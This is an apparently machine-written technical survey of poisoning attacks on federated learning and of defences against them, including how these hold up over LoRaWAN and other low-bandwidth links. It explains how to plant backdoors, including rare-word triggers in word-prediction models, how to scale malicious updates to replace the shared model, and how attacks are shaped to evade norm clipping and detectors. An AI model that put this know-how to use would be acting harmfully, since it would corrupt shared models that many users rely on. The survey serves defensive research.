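# Defences against poisoned updates in federated learning, and where they fail on low-bandwidth, intermittently connected devices

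## Federated learning and how clients poison the shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, which a central server merges into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is excellent training material but much of it is too private to collect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a security survey with its own experiments, lists real-world uses including word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

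Because the data stays on the device, the server cannot look at it or check that the device trained on it properly, so whoever controls a device can send the server any numbers at all. Damaging the shared model in this way, or by corrupting the data that a device trains on, is called poisoning. Researchers have proposed many defences, but Pravija Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who reviewed work from 2017 to 2026 in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, judge that methods for merging the devices' changes are still at an early stage. They also complain that researchers use different datasets, attacks and measures in their tests, which makes it hard to tell which defence is better.

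### One round of training

A model, for present purposes, is a list of numbers called parameters, often millions of them. The server keeps the current list, the global model. The devices that train on their own data and report to the server are its clients. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round of FederatedAveraging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends each of them the global model, wₜ.
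2. Each client k trains that model on its own nₖ examples. It works through them in small batches and after each batch shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error.
3. The client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with. The difference, uₖ, is its update, and it sends this to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples, and adds the average to the global model.

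In symbols:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) uₖ

The sum runs over the cohort, the clients whose updates the server combines in that round, and n is the total number of examples they hold. *FedBlock* (2024), which proposes federated learning on a blockchain, applies the same average to whole trained models instead of updates. The result is identical because the weights add up to one.

Take a model with only two parameters, currently (1, 2), and a cohort of three clients.

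| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1/4 | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.05, −0.025) |
| B | 100 | 1/4 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.025) |
| C | 200 | 1/2 | (0.1, −0.2) | (0.05, −0.1) |
| Sum | 400 | 1 | | (0.2, −0.1) |

The new global model is (1.2, 1.9), and the next round starts from there.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not generally produce a sensible network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each model on its own 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either model. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every client in a round from the same parameters, wₜ.

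That is easy to arrange in synchronous training, where the server waits for a cohort that started from the same model. In asynchronous training, the server uses each update as it arrives, and a slow client may have trained on a model several rounds old. This lag, counted in rounds, is the update's staleness. Pravija Raj P V and colleagues report that fully asynchronous schemes have tended to produce less accurate models, and that the usual remedies are to drop old updates or give them less weight.

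Clients also hold different data. One person's photos or messages do not represent everyone's, so honest updates point in different directions. Such data is called heterogeneous, or "non-IID". Availability can make this worse, since phones are often offline and do not connect at random times. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different hours, so a round may draw mostly on one group.

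### Secure aggregation

Updates reveal less than raw data, but they still reveal something about it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that a word-prediction model typically has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, which changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the user's recent words. Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update.

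In the basic form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to add up 2, 4 and 1, counting modulo 100 (only the last two digits matter). A and B share the number 30, A and C share 50, and B and C share 20. A sends 2 + 30 + 50 = 82. B sends 4 − 30 + 20, which is 94 modulo 100, and C sends 1 − 50 − 20, which is 31. Each message looks random, but they add up to 207, or 7 modulo 100, which is the correct total.

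If C goes offline before sending, its numbers stay in the sum and spoil it. To prevent this, the full protocol has clients hold encrypted fragments of one another's secrets, which the server can use to rebuild and remove the leftover masks. This works even if up to a third of the clients drop out. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, the protocol makes each client send 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

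The masks that hide a user's vocabulary also hide poisoned updates, which makes them harder to defend against. The server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot identify which client corrupted it.

### Kinds of poisoning and how to measure the damage

An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its training data or tamper with the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by relabelling pictures of fish as dogs, and then lets the normal training program run. Because that program still computes the update, the harm the update can do is limited. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can send any list of numbers of the right length. Many attacks combine the two by training on corrupted data and then altering the resulting update. Researchers often call malicious clients "Byzantine", a term from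 distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way.

Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs that the attacker has chosen, and leaves it accurate on everything else. In *GShield*, Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) express this as a model that gives the correct label for a clean input X and the attacker's label for X + Δ, where Δ is a trigger such as a small pattern of pixels. The trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally in the input, so that nobody has to alter the input. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and made a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word they had chosen.

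Each of these two aims has its own measure. Test error is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong; many papers instead report accuracy, which is 100% minus the test error. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs for which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Test error alone will not reveal a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues tested plain averaging on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against seven attacks that used corrupted data, some of which also manipulated updates. Accuracy averaged 89.6%, which might suggest only that the model was mediocre, while the attack success rate averaged 76.7%.

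The attack success rate can also mislead. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a study of backdoors planted by several clients together, excludes test inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, because even a clean model would get some of these right and appear to have a backdoor. In one experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a failed attack still showed a 10% success rate because a tenth of the pictures were birds, the target class. The rate also depends on when it is measured, since honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor once the attacker stops. Twelve of the nineteen studies Lian and colleagues reviewed did not report success over a stretch of purely honest rounds, so their results measure how well a backdoor works under continuing attack, not how long it lasts.

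### Why averaging gives one client unlimited influence

In the three-client example, an attacker who controls B can set the next global model to any value. To make it (5, −3) instead of (1.2, 1.9), the attacker needs a total change of (4, −5). A and C together contribute (0.1, −0.125), so B must contribute (3.9, −4.875). The server multiplies B's update by 1/4, so the attacker sends four times that amount, (15.6, −19.5).

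Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case in a couple of lines. Let the server compute any weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ of the clients' vectors, with no weight equal to zero, and let U be the result that the attacker wants. The attacker, as client n, submits

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything except U cancels. Recruiting more honest clients does not help. In a cohort of a thousand equal clients the attacker multiplies by a thousand instead of by four, and the message is no longer than before. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but for that it would have to know which client to exclude.

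The proof assumes the attacker can see everyone else's updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that the attack works without this knowledge. As training converges, honest updates point in different directions and nearly cancel, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero. In the example, B would send (16, −20) and the global model would come out at (5.1, −3.125), close to the target. They called this attack model replacement. The attacker prepares a complete model that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor, then scales up its difference from the current global model so that it survives the averaging. In both of their main experiments, the scaling factor was 100.

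One malicious client taking part in one round was enough to plant a backdoor. Accuracy on the backdoor task jumped to almost 100% at once and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer. An attacker who only corrupted the training data failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos, controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. For word prediction, 8 malicious clients out of some 80,000 were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning would need, 400 in one place and 2.5% of all clients (about 2,000) in another, but either is at least fifty times as many.

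Untargeted attacks also greatly reduce the accuracy of models trained with plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 62.4% on MNIST and 57.2% on CIFAR-10 across eight kinds of manipulated update. Without an attack, the average over all the defences they tested was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Heterogeneous data made the damage worse. On MNIST, when clients took a single training step per round, the accuracy of plain averaging under attack was 71.2% if all clients held similar data and 47.0% if they did not.

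An enlarged update is conspicuous. In the example, B's update vector is about a hundred times as long as A's. A server that sees individual updates could reject or shrink it, and much of the work on defences starts from that observation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated this and trained their malicious model with a penalty for looking unusual to the server's detector. Such an attack is easier to hide when data varies between users, because the server has to accept unusual updates to learn from unusual users.

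### What the attacker controls and knows

How well a defence works depends on its threat model, a list of what the attacker can and cannot do. Most papers on poisoning assume that f of the n clients are malicious. They also assume that the attacker controls those clients' data, training and updates, and may change tactics from round to round, but does not control the honest clients or how the server combines updates. The largest f allowed depends on the defence.

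The server is assumed to be honest. Sameera K. M. and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and work on privacy usually weakens it only to "honest but curious", meaning the server follows the protocol but reads whatever it can. *PRoVeFL* (2026) objects that a compromised server could compute the wrong average. This objection is fair, and no defence that runs on the server can address it.

Several malicious clients are a more realistic assumption than one, because an attacker who can take over one device in a fleet can often take over more, or can register fake ones. In 875 training runs, Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration where they measured it, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. Yet in one setting, a single attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the success rate of four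 attackers. The number of poisoned updates that reach the server is therefore what matters, and it depends on how often malicious clients take part as well as on how many there are. Many experiments don't show the effect of how often clients take part. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, for example, every client takes part in every round, which devices that are often offline cannot do.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything, including the honest updates and the server's formula. *FLAegis* (2025) assumes that malicious clients can see one another's updates but not the honest ones. *XFED* (2026) separates attacks that use knowledge of the server's formula from attacks that do not. Assuming a fully informed attacker is safer for the defender, even if few real attackers could know that much, because a defence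 that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less.

Knowing more about the other clients also doesn't always make an attack more effective. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that sending random noise, which requires no such knowledge, reduced accuracy to 50.3% on average across the defences. An elaborate attack designed to evade one particular defence reduced it to 50.5%. Another well-known attack, which needs statistics of the honest updates, had little effect (70.1%), apparently because its standard setting was too weak for that dataset. These averages combine strong and weak defences. The stronger ones stop random noise fairly easily, so the subtler attacks matter against them.

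Each of the subtler attacks exploits an assumption behind a defence. If the server assumes that malicious updates stand out, the attacker keeps them within the natural spread of the honest ones and has several clients shift theirs in the same direction. Some defences guarantee only that the combined update lies close to the honest average. When that average is a short vector, the combined update can be close to it and still point the opposite way, which reverses training progress. Other defences trust any update that resembles an honest one, so the attacker repeatedly submits copies of one honest client's update, giving that client's data far too much influence without sending an abnormal message. Backdoors can also last longer than expected when the attacker puts them into parameters that honest clients rarely change and so rarely overwrite.

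### Where a defence can act

Surveys classify defences in different ways. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, divides them into four classes, one of which changes how clients train. For a server that cannot rely on its clients, the important distinction is when it can intervene, which it can do at three points.

Before combining the updates, the server can shrink those that are too long or discard those that look wrong. It can also replace the average with another aggregation rule, which is the formula for combining updates. An aggregation rule is robust if a limited number of malicious clients can move its result only a limited distance. Blanchard and colleagues argue that no weighted average with fixed weights is robust. Most of these defences require the server to have access to each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

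The server can also combine the updates and test the new global model before adopting it, either on its own data or by asking clients to test it on theirs. This works with secure aggregation because the test needs only the combined model. If clients do the testing, though, they have to download the new model and report their results in time.

Finally, a defence can act after someone has found an attack, perhaps many rounds later. By then the poisoned updates have affected every version of the model since, and removing the malicious clients does not undo the damage. The simplest repair is for the server to discard the model and retrain from scratch with the remaining clients, all of whom must still be reachable and willing to repeat the work.

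## What low-bandwidth, intermittently connected devices can send and receive

Phones used for federated learning have a good connection at least some of the time. A soil probe in a field or a vibration sensor on a remote bridge may have only a small battery and a radio that transmits a few hundred or a few thousand bits a second. Defences against poisoning differ in how much data clients must send, download and resend, so whether a defence works on such a device depends on how much its radio can carry.

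A device may be limited in four ways. Its data rate may be low, so each message takes a long time to send. Its airtime may be limited, so even a fast radio has to stay silent most of the time. Packets may get lost. The device may also be unreachable because it is asleep, out of range or out of power. Compressing an update helps with a low data rate and limited airtime. Sending redundant packets makes up for lost ones but uses more airtime. Neither helps while the device is unreachable.

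### Data rates and frame sizes

LoRaWAN is a network standard for battery-powered devices that send small messages over long distances. The devices transmit to a gateway, which passes the messages on to a server. The LoRa Alliance (2025), the industry group behind the standard, counts more than 100 million connected devices worldwide.

LoRaWAN buys range with speed. Each device has a setting called the spreading factor, usually between 7 and 12. A higher value makes each frame (a single radio message) last longer, which lets the receiver pick up a weaker signal. Distant devices therefore use high values and nearby ones low values. The LoRa Alliance's *RP002-1.0.3 LoRaWAN® Regional Parameters* (2021) give these figures for the settings that every device in the main European band must support:

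| Spreading factor | Data rate (bit/s) | Most data in one frame (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 250 | 51 |
| 11 | 440 | 51 |
| 10 | 980 | 51 |
| 9 | 1,760 | 115 |
| 8 | 3,125 | 222 |
| 7 | 5,470 | 222 |

The frame sizes are the same in the LoRa Alliance's *RP002-1.0.5 LoRaWAN Regional Parameters* (2025), and the largest frames can carry 242 bytes on networks without repeaters. *Federated Learning Over LoRa Networks* (Singh and Borkotoky, 2025) gives LoRaWAN rates of 300 bit/s to 27 kbit/s, but the 2021 European table has no 27 kbit/s rate. Its optional settings reach 11 kbit/s with LoRa and 50 kbit/s with a different kind of signal. In November 2025 the LoRa Alliance added rates of 9.4 and 15.6 kbit/s, which need a stronger signal.

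NB-IoT and LTE-M connect small devices through mobile phone networks and are much faster. *Learning, Computing, and Trustworthiness in Intelligent IoT Environments* (Soret, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives NB-IoT a peak rate of 250 kbit/s, about 46 times the fastest rate in the table above. But an idle NB-IoT device must exchange four messages with the base station before it can send data. If two devices pick the same opening signal, they may have to wait a random time and try again.

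*Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) is mainly about a flawed dataset for detecting attacks on farm equipment, but it also includes a federated experiment in which five clients trained a small network of 28,450 parameters. Galal calculated how long the uploads would take over several kinds of link. Over LoRaWAN at 5.47 kbit/s, one round would take 832 seconds, or nearly 14 minutes, and twenty rounds would take 4.6 hours. Twenty rounds would take 6.1 minutes over NB-IoT and 1.5 minutes over LTE-M, for which Galal assumes 1,000 kbit/s.

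The 832 seconds cover five uploads of about 166 seconds each. This is a lower bound, because Galal divided the model's size by the nominal data rate, which leaves out frame headers, lost frames and the download of the global model. Galal concludes that the uplink is a bigger obstacle than heterogeneous data. When each client held data from only one type of sensor, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by only 0.0037. However, the task was easy, with every version of the model scoring above 0.99, so heterogeneous data may well matter more on harder tasks.

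### Airtime

Galal's 4.6 hours also assume that the radios may transmit without a break, which European rules forbid. LoRaWAN uses frequencies that many kinds of device share without a licence, and the rules keep any one of them from occupying the air for long. ETSI (2025), the European standards body for telecommunications, sets most of these limits as a duty cycle, the share of an hour that a device may spend transmitting. The limit depends on the sub-band:

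| Frequencies (MHz) | Duty cycle | Airtime per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 863–865 | 0.1% | 3.6 s |
| 865–868 | 1% | 36 s |
| 868.0–868.6 | 1% | 36 s |
| 868.7–869.2 | 0.1% | 3.6 s |
| 869.4–869.65 | 10% | 360 s |

The three channels that every European LoRaWAN device must support lie between 868.0 and 868.6 MHz, so the usual duty-cycle limit is 1%. Each sub-band has its own allowance, so a device that switches between sub-bands can transmit for longer in total. ETSI also lets devices check that a channel is free before each transmission instead of keeping to a duty cycle. They may then transmit for 100 seconds an hour in each 200 kHz of spectrum, but for no more than one second at a time. LoRaWAN did not use this option as of the LoRa Alliance's 2021 edition. The United States has no duty-cycle limit for LoRaWAN, but a single transmission on most uplink channels may last at most 0.4 seconds.

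A 1% duty cycle lets a device transmit for 864 seconds a day. In that time it can send 27 kB at the slowest rate in the LoRaWAN table and 591 kB at the fastest, headers included. Network operators can set stricter limits than the law does. The Things Network, a public LoRaWAN network, allows each device 30 seconds of uplink and ten downlink messages a day, according to its user guide *EU863-870 MHz Band*. In 30 seconds, a device can send about 20 kB at the fastest rate in the table.

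NB-IoT and LTE-M use mobile operators' licensed spectrum, so these duty cycles do not apply to them. The next table shows how much difference this makes for updates of three sizes. The middle one is Galal's model at four bytes per parameter. The other two are the compressed and full updates from a simulation of bridge monitoring in *Federated Learning for Remote IoT over LPWAN* (Bandaru, Singh and colleagues, 2026). All times are calculated from nominal data rates, without headers or losses. The LoRaWAN times are how often, on average, a client could send such an update at a 1% duty cycle, and the mobile network times are how long one upload takes.

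| Size of update | LoRaWAN, 250 bit/s | LoRaWAN, 5,470 bit/s | NB-IoT, 250 kbit/s | LTE-M, 1,000 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kB | every 4.4 hours | every 12 minutes | 0.16 s | 0.04 s |
| 114 kB | every 4.2 days | every 4.6 hours | 3.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 8,420 kB | every 312 days | every 14 days | 4.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

A client in Galal's experiment would therefore need 4.6 hours for each upload. Galal gives the same figure for all twenty rounds, but the match is a coincidence. Twenty rounds would take nearly four days even if all five clients sent at the same time. Galal concludes that federated learning in this form cannot be deployed over LoRaWAN. That seems too strong for a model that a farm retrains a few times a year, but LoRaWAN leaves little room for a defence that multiplies the traffic.

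### Receiving the global model

Clients also have to download the global model, and the LoRaWAN devices that use the least power are particularly bad at this. The standard has three classes of device, which differ in when they switch on their receivers.

A Class A device, the kind that uses the least power, sleeps until it has something to send. By default, it listens briefly one second and two seconds after each transmission, then goes back to sleep. The server cannot wake the device and must wait for another uplink before sending the next downlink frame. Galal's model would fill 513 frames of 222 bytes, so a Class A client would have to transmit 513 times to receive it. On The Things Network, at ten downlink messages a day, this would take 51 days. Singh and Borkotoky left Class A out of their simulator because it cannot receive one frame after another.

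Class B devices also wake at fixed times, called ping slots, which they synchronise with a signal from the gateway. By default, a slot occurs every 128 seconds, though the network can change this. At the default data rate for these slots, a frame holds at most 115 bytes, so Galal's model would fill 990 frames and take about 35 hours to receive at one frame per slot. Class C devices listen whenever they are not transmitting, which removes the wait between slots but uses much more power.

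The gateway also has a duty-cycle limit. By default, it sends Class B messages at 1,760 bit/s in the sub-band with the 10% limit, so it can send about 79 kB an hour across all its clients. Broadcasting the global model takes the same airtime however many clients are listening. Anything sent to one client, such as a past model that it missed, also counts towards the 79 kB.

### Lost frames

LoRaWAN devices usually transmit without checking whether another device is already sending, so some frames are lost in collisions, and others arrive too weak to decode. Losing an occasional reading matters little for a weather station, but a client that has received 99 of the 100 frames of a compressed model may not be able to use any of it. If each frame has a 95% chance of arriving, independently of the others, all 100 arrive in only 0.6% of attempts.

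The remedy is an error-correcting code. The sender turns the 100 frames into, say, 200 mixtures of the originals, any 100 of which are enough to rebuild the message. At the same loss rate, about 190 arrive, far more than the receiver needs.

Singh and Borkotoky simulated 20 clients training on MNIST within 500 metres of a server, which picked eight of them at random for each round. All the devices were Class B, kept to a 1% duty cycle and compressed everything they sent. Every client already had the starting model for the first round, but without the error-correcting code, clients rarely received the whole global model after that. They couldn't train without it, so there were hardly any updates after the first round, and accuracy stayed extremely poor at every spreading factor tested. Adding the code improved accuracy drastically.

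The code doubled the number of frames sent but increased the completion time in round 15 by only about 49% with a spreading factor of 9. As the model converged, more of its parameters came close enough to zero for the server to drop them, so the message became shorter.

The download would take longer on a real network than in the simulation. The simulated ping slots are 30 milliseconds apart instead of the default 128 seconds, and only the first frame of a message has to wait for one. The simulator also sends a whole message without pausing, then waits until the average duty cycle falls to 1%, whereas ETSI's limit applies to each hour. These differences don't weaken the finding about lost frames.

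Lost transmissions also change which clients' updates reach the server. Signals weaken with distance, so clients far from the gateway miss more rounds. If an attacker's device is close to the gateway, its updates get through more often than those of distant honest clients. The share of malicious updates in a cohort can then be higher than the share of malicious clients in the network, the figure most guarantees refer to.

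### A complete training run over LoRa

Bandaru and colleagues simulated a full training run with heavily compressed updates. They used real sensor data from a long cable-stayed bridge in China to train a model to sort vibration signals into seven classes, such as normal, missing or drifting. Each of the seven clients held only one class, which made the data as heterogeneous as possible. One client had 527 examples and another had 13,575. The clients started with a pretrained image-recognition network and trained only a new final part, which had about 2.1 million parameters.

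At four bytes per parameter, the raw update came to 8,420 kB. The clients reduced it in three steps:

1. They kept only the 0.1% of entries with the largest absolute values, together with their positions, which left 16.8 kB.
2. They stored each value in one byte instead of four, which left 10.6 kB.
3. They applied a standard lossless compression program, which left about 5 kB.

An error-correcting code then doubled the number of frames.

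With full updates over a perfect link, accuracy reached about 90%. Compressing the updates lowered it to 85%, and sending the compressed updates over simulated LoRa links lowered it further, to about 83%. Compression therefore caused most of the loss, at least when the researchers chose the spreading factor well. When they chose it to suit the client with the most data, rounds were much shorter, but some of the other clients could no longer receive the model, and accuracy levelled off at about 68%. With each missing client, training lost a whole class of signals. A defence that wrongly excluded an honest client would do the same damage.

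The best method of choosing the spreading factor weighted each client's chance of receiving the model by its amount of data. With it, the model reached 80% accuracy after 5.2 hours of total airtime, with no duty cycle applied. In an average round, the server transmitted for 6.87 minutes and each client for 6.57 minutes.

These airtimes imply that under a 1% duty cycle, which allows 36 seconds of transmission an hour, the server needs about 11.5 hours to send out the model. The clients cannot start training until they have all of it, and then need another 11 hours to send their updates. One round therefore takes about 22 hours, and twenty rounds, after which accuracy was about 83%, take nearly 19 days. Multiplying the study's 5.2 hours by a hundred gives a similar total of 520 hours, or about 22 days. If the gateway transmits in the sub-band with the 10% limit, a round takes about 12 hours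 and twenty rounds take ten days. On The Things Network, a single upload would use up 13 days of a client's airtime allowance.

The download in this study takes about as long as the upload, so it must also be about 5 kB. That is too small to hold 2.1 million parameters, so the download can only contain changes to some of them. A client that missed earlier broadcasts could not work out the current model from the latest broadcast alone, and would need either the missing changes or a full copy.

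### Absent devices

None of the three radio studies covers devices that are asleep, out of range or out of power. In the bridge simulation, all seven clients take part in every round unless they fail to receive the model. Singh and Borkotoky's 20 clients are always available when the server picks them, and Galal counts an upload from every client in every round.

Phones are also absent most of the time, but their absence is easier to plan around. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, in which a phone takes part only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. McMahan and colleagues had expected phones to take part under similar conditions, and assumed they could upload at up to about one megabyte a second. That is about 1,460 times the fastest rate that every European LoRaWAN device must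 support, and about 146,000 times what such a device can average at a 1% duty cycle.

A phone that has been offline for a week can therefore download the current model in seconds and start training from it. Sending a sensor on the bridge all 2.1 million trained parameters would use the gateway's entire Class B allowance for more than four days, so in practice the sensor would have to train from its old copy.

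## Limiting the size of each update

One client can control a plain average of the updates because it can send an update of any length. With norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length and shrinks every longer update to it. Clients send and receive nothing extra, so clipping works even for a sensor whose radio can barely carry one update.

### What clipping guarantees

The length, or norm, of an update u is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖u‖. With a limit C, the server replaces u with

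clip(u) = u × min(1, C / ‖u‖)

An update of length C or less stays as it is. A longer one keeps its direction but comes out with length C.

In the earlier three-client example, both honest updates have a length of about 0.22. The attacker wanted to move the model from (1, 2) to (5, −3) and sent (15.6, −19.5), which has a length of about 25. With a limit of 0.3, the server shrinks the attacker's update to (0.19, −0.23). The new model is (1.15, 1.82), close to the (1.2, 1.9) that honest training would have produced.

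Suppose the server gives each of the n clients in a cohort the same weight, and f of them are malicious. Each malicious update has length at most C and weight 1/n, so together they move the average by at most fC/n, even if they all point the same way. Doubling the cohort by recruiting honest clients therefore halves what one attacker can do, whereas recruiting them did not help against the attack on plain averaging. But the bound depends on the equal weights. FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples, which the server cannot verify, so a malicious client could claim a million examples and raise its weight from 1/n to almost 1.

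The bound also applies to only one round. An attacker who pushes in the same direction for T rounds can add up to fCT/n. If one client in ten is malicious and the limit is 1, the attacker can add up to 0.1 per round, or 10 over 100 rounds, which is ten times the longest update the server accepts from any client. The real drift may be smaller, because honest clients train from the shifted model and pull it back wherever the shift makes it perform worse on their own data. The drift depends on how many malicious updates arrive, regardless of who sends them, which fits the experiments of Lian and colleagues.

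Clipping limits an attacker's influence without identifying the attacker, so a malicious client that stays within the limit can take part throughout training. But clipping never excludes an honest client by mistake, an error that would have been harmful in the bridge simulation.

### Backdoors made from common and rare inputs

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues ran the first thorough test of clipping against backdoors in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), with encouraging results. They trained a digit classifier on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. There were 3,383 clients with about 100 images each, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker controlled one client in every round and wanted the model to read the 7s of certain writers as 1s. It knew the limit on update size, so it trained its backdoored model to keep the update within that limit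 even after scaling it up.

In most rounds, at least 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was too loose to stop it. With the limit at 3, the attacker could still move the average by up to 3/30 = 0.1 per round, or 10 over 100 rounds. The backdoor failed anyway, probably in part because honest clients also held some of the targeted 7s with correct labels, and their updates kept correcting the model.

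Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, removed that help by choosing backdoor inputs so rare that honest clients were unlikely to hold any. For CIFAR-10, they used photos of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". For a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, they used positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative". The server used limits of 2 and 1.5, ten clients took part in each round, and the attacker attacked only once every ten rounds.

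In Wang and colleagues' study, an attacker who only corrupted training data still planted the backdoor, though slowly, over a series of clipped updates. An attacker who also kept its model within a set distance of the global model during training passed every defence tested. With equal weights, the CIFAR-10 attacker could move the average by at most 0.2 per attack, or 2 over 100 rounds, a fifth of the distance available to Sun and colleagues' attacker, which had failed. The two studies used different networks, so these distances are not strictly comparable. But the attack weakened when Wang and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare inputs, which supports the view that honest data was much of the reason the earlier attack failed. The attack remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of the copies.

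Language models have many rare inputs, and *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the parameters belonging to rare words. Under the tightest limit that left ordinary accuracy intact, the backdoor developed a little less smoothly but ended up almost as strong. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping cut backdoor accuracy to 43% on tweets, but only to between 60% and 70% on three word-prediction tasks built from Reddit comments, which is still high enough to be useful to an attacker.

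### Pushing the same way every round

The drift bound suggests a simple untargeted attack in which the attacker picks a direction for its updates and never changes it. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces this attack as PoisonedFL. The attacker registers fake clients, such as phones simulated on a laptop, and does not need to know the honest updates or the defence.

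1. Before the first round, the attacker decides at random for each parameter whether to push it up or down, and keeps to this choice throughout.
2. In every round, each fake client sends an update with those signs. The attacker estimates how large honest entries are from the last change in the global model, and sizes its own to match.
3. The attacker checks whether the global model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If it has not, the server is probably discarding the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

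The third step is unnecessary against clipping. Fake clients that always sent enormous updates did about as well, because clipping an update doesn't change its direction.

Earlier attacks changed direction too often. MPAF, for example, pushes the model towards a random one, but in a test on MNIST more than 35% of the update signs flipped from one round to the next, which cancelled out much of the push.

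In the main experiments, there were 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, and a tenth of them took part in each round. The server set the limit to the average length of the honest updates, which a real server could not know exactly. The test errors under clipping were:

| Dataset | Task | No attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | 2.33% | 90.26% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 kinds of clothing | 15.57% | 86.33% |
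| Purchase | 100 shopping styles | 8.26% | 70.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 34.99% | 90.02% |
| FEMNIST | 62 handwritten characters | 26.17% | 95.54% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the model had become no better than random guessing, which gives an error of 90% with ten classes. MPAF had raised the error on MNIST to only 31%. Training on MNIST ran for 6,000 rounds, and about a sixth of the clients in each round were fake, so if the limit stayed constant, the bound would allow a drift of about 1,000 times C. On Purchase, Xie, Fang and Gong measured a distance of 339 between the initial and final models with PoisonedFL, and at most 32 with the seven other attacks.

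On CIFAR-10, clipping failed when the number of fake clients was just 5% of the number of honest ones. On FashionMNIST, changing the share of clients selected per round from 1% to 100% made almost no difference. The bound predicts this, because the fraction f/n stays the same on average. Receiving updates from only a few sensors at a time therefore does not protect a network.

The server could try to limit total drift by shrinking the model's whole change since the start of training to a fixed length. In a test on the Purchase dataset with another aggregation rule, this lowered the error, but the error stayed high because shrinking the change does not correct its direction.

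Since then, clipping has served mainly as a baseline or as one part of a larger defence. *SABRE-FL* (2025) compares its own backdoor detector with clipping, and *DOPA* (2025) tests its new attack against defences that include clipping limits of 1.0 and 0.1. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes FLAME, a defence that discards updates whose direction looks suspicious, then clips the rest and adds noise. Attackers have also adapted to clipping. One attack on small connected devices in Lian and colleagues' review adjusts the updates of several malicious clients so that each becomes shorter while their sum stays the same.

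### Measuring from a moving centre

Ordinary clipping measures an update's length from zero. If honest clients all want to move the model a long way in the same direction, the limit must be generous, and an attacker can use the same allowance to push the opposite way. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed, measures from an estimate v of what the update should be:

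v_new = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − v) × min(1, C / ‖uᵢ − v‖)

The default for v is the combined update from the previous round. The server can repeat the step, but once is usually enough.

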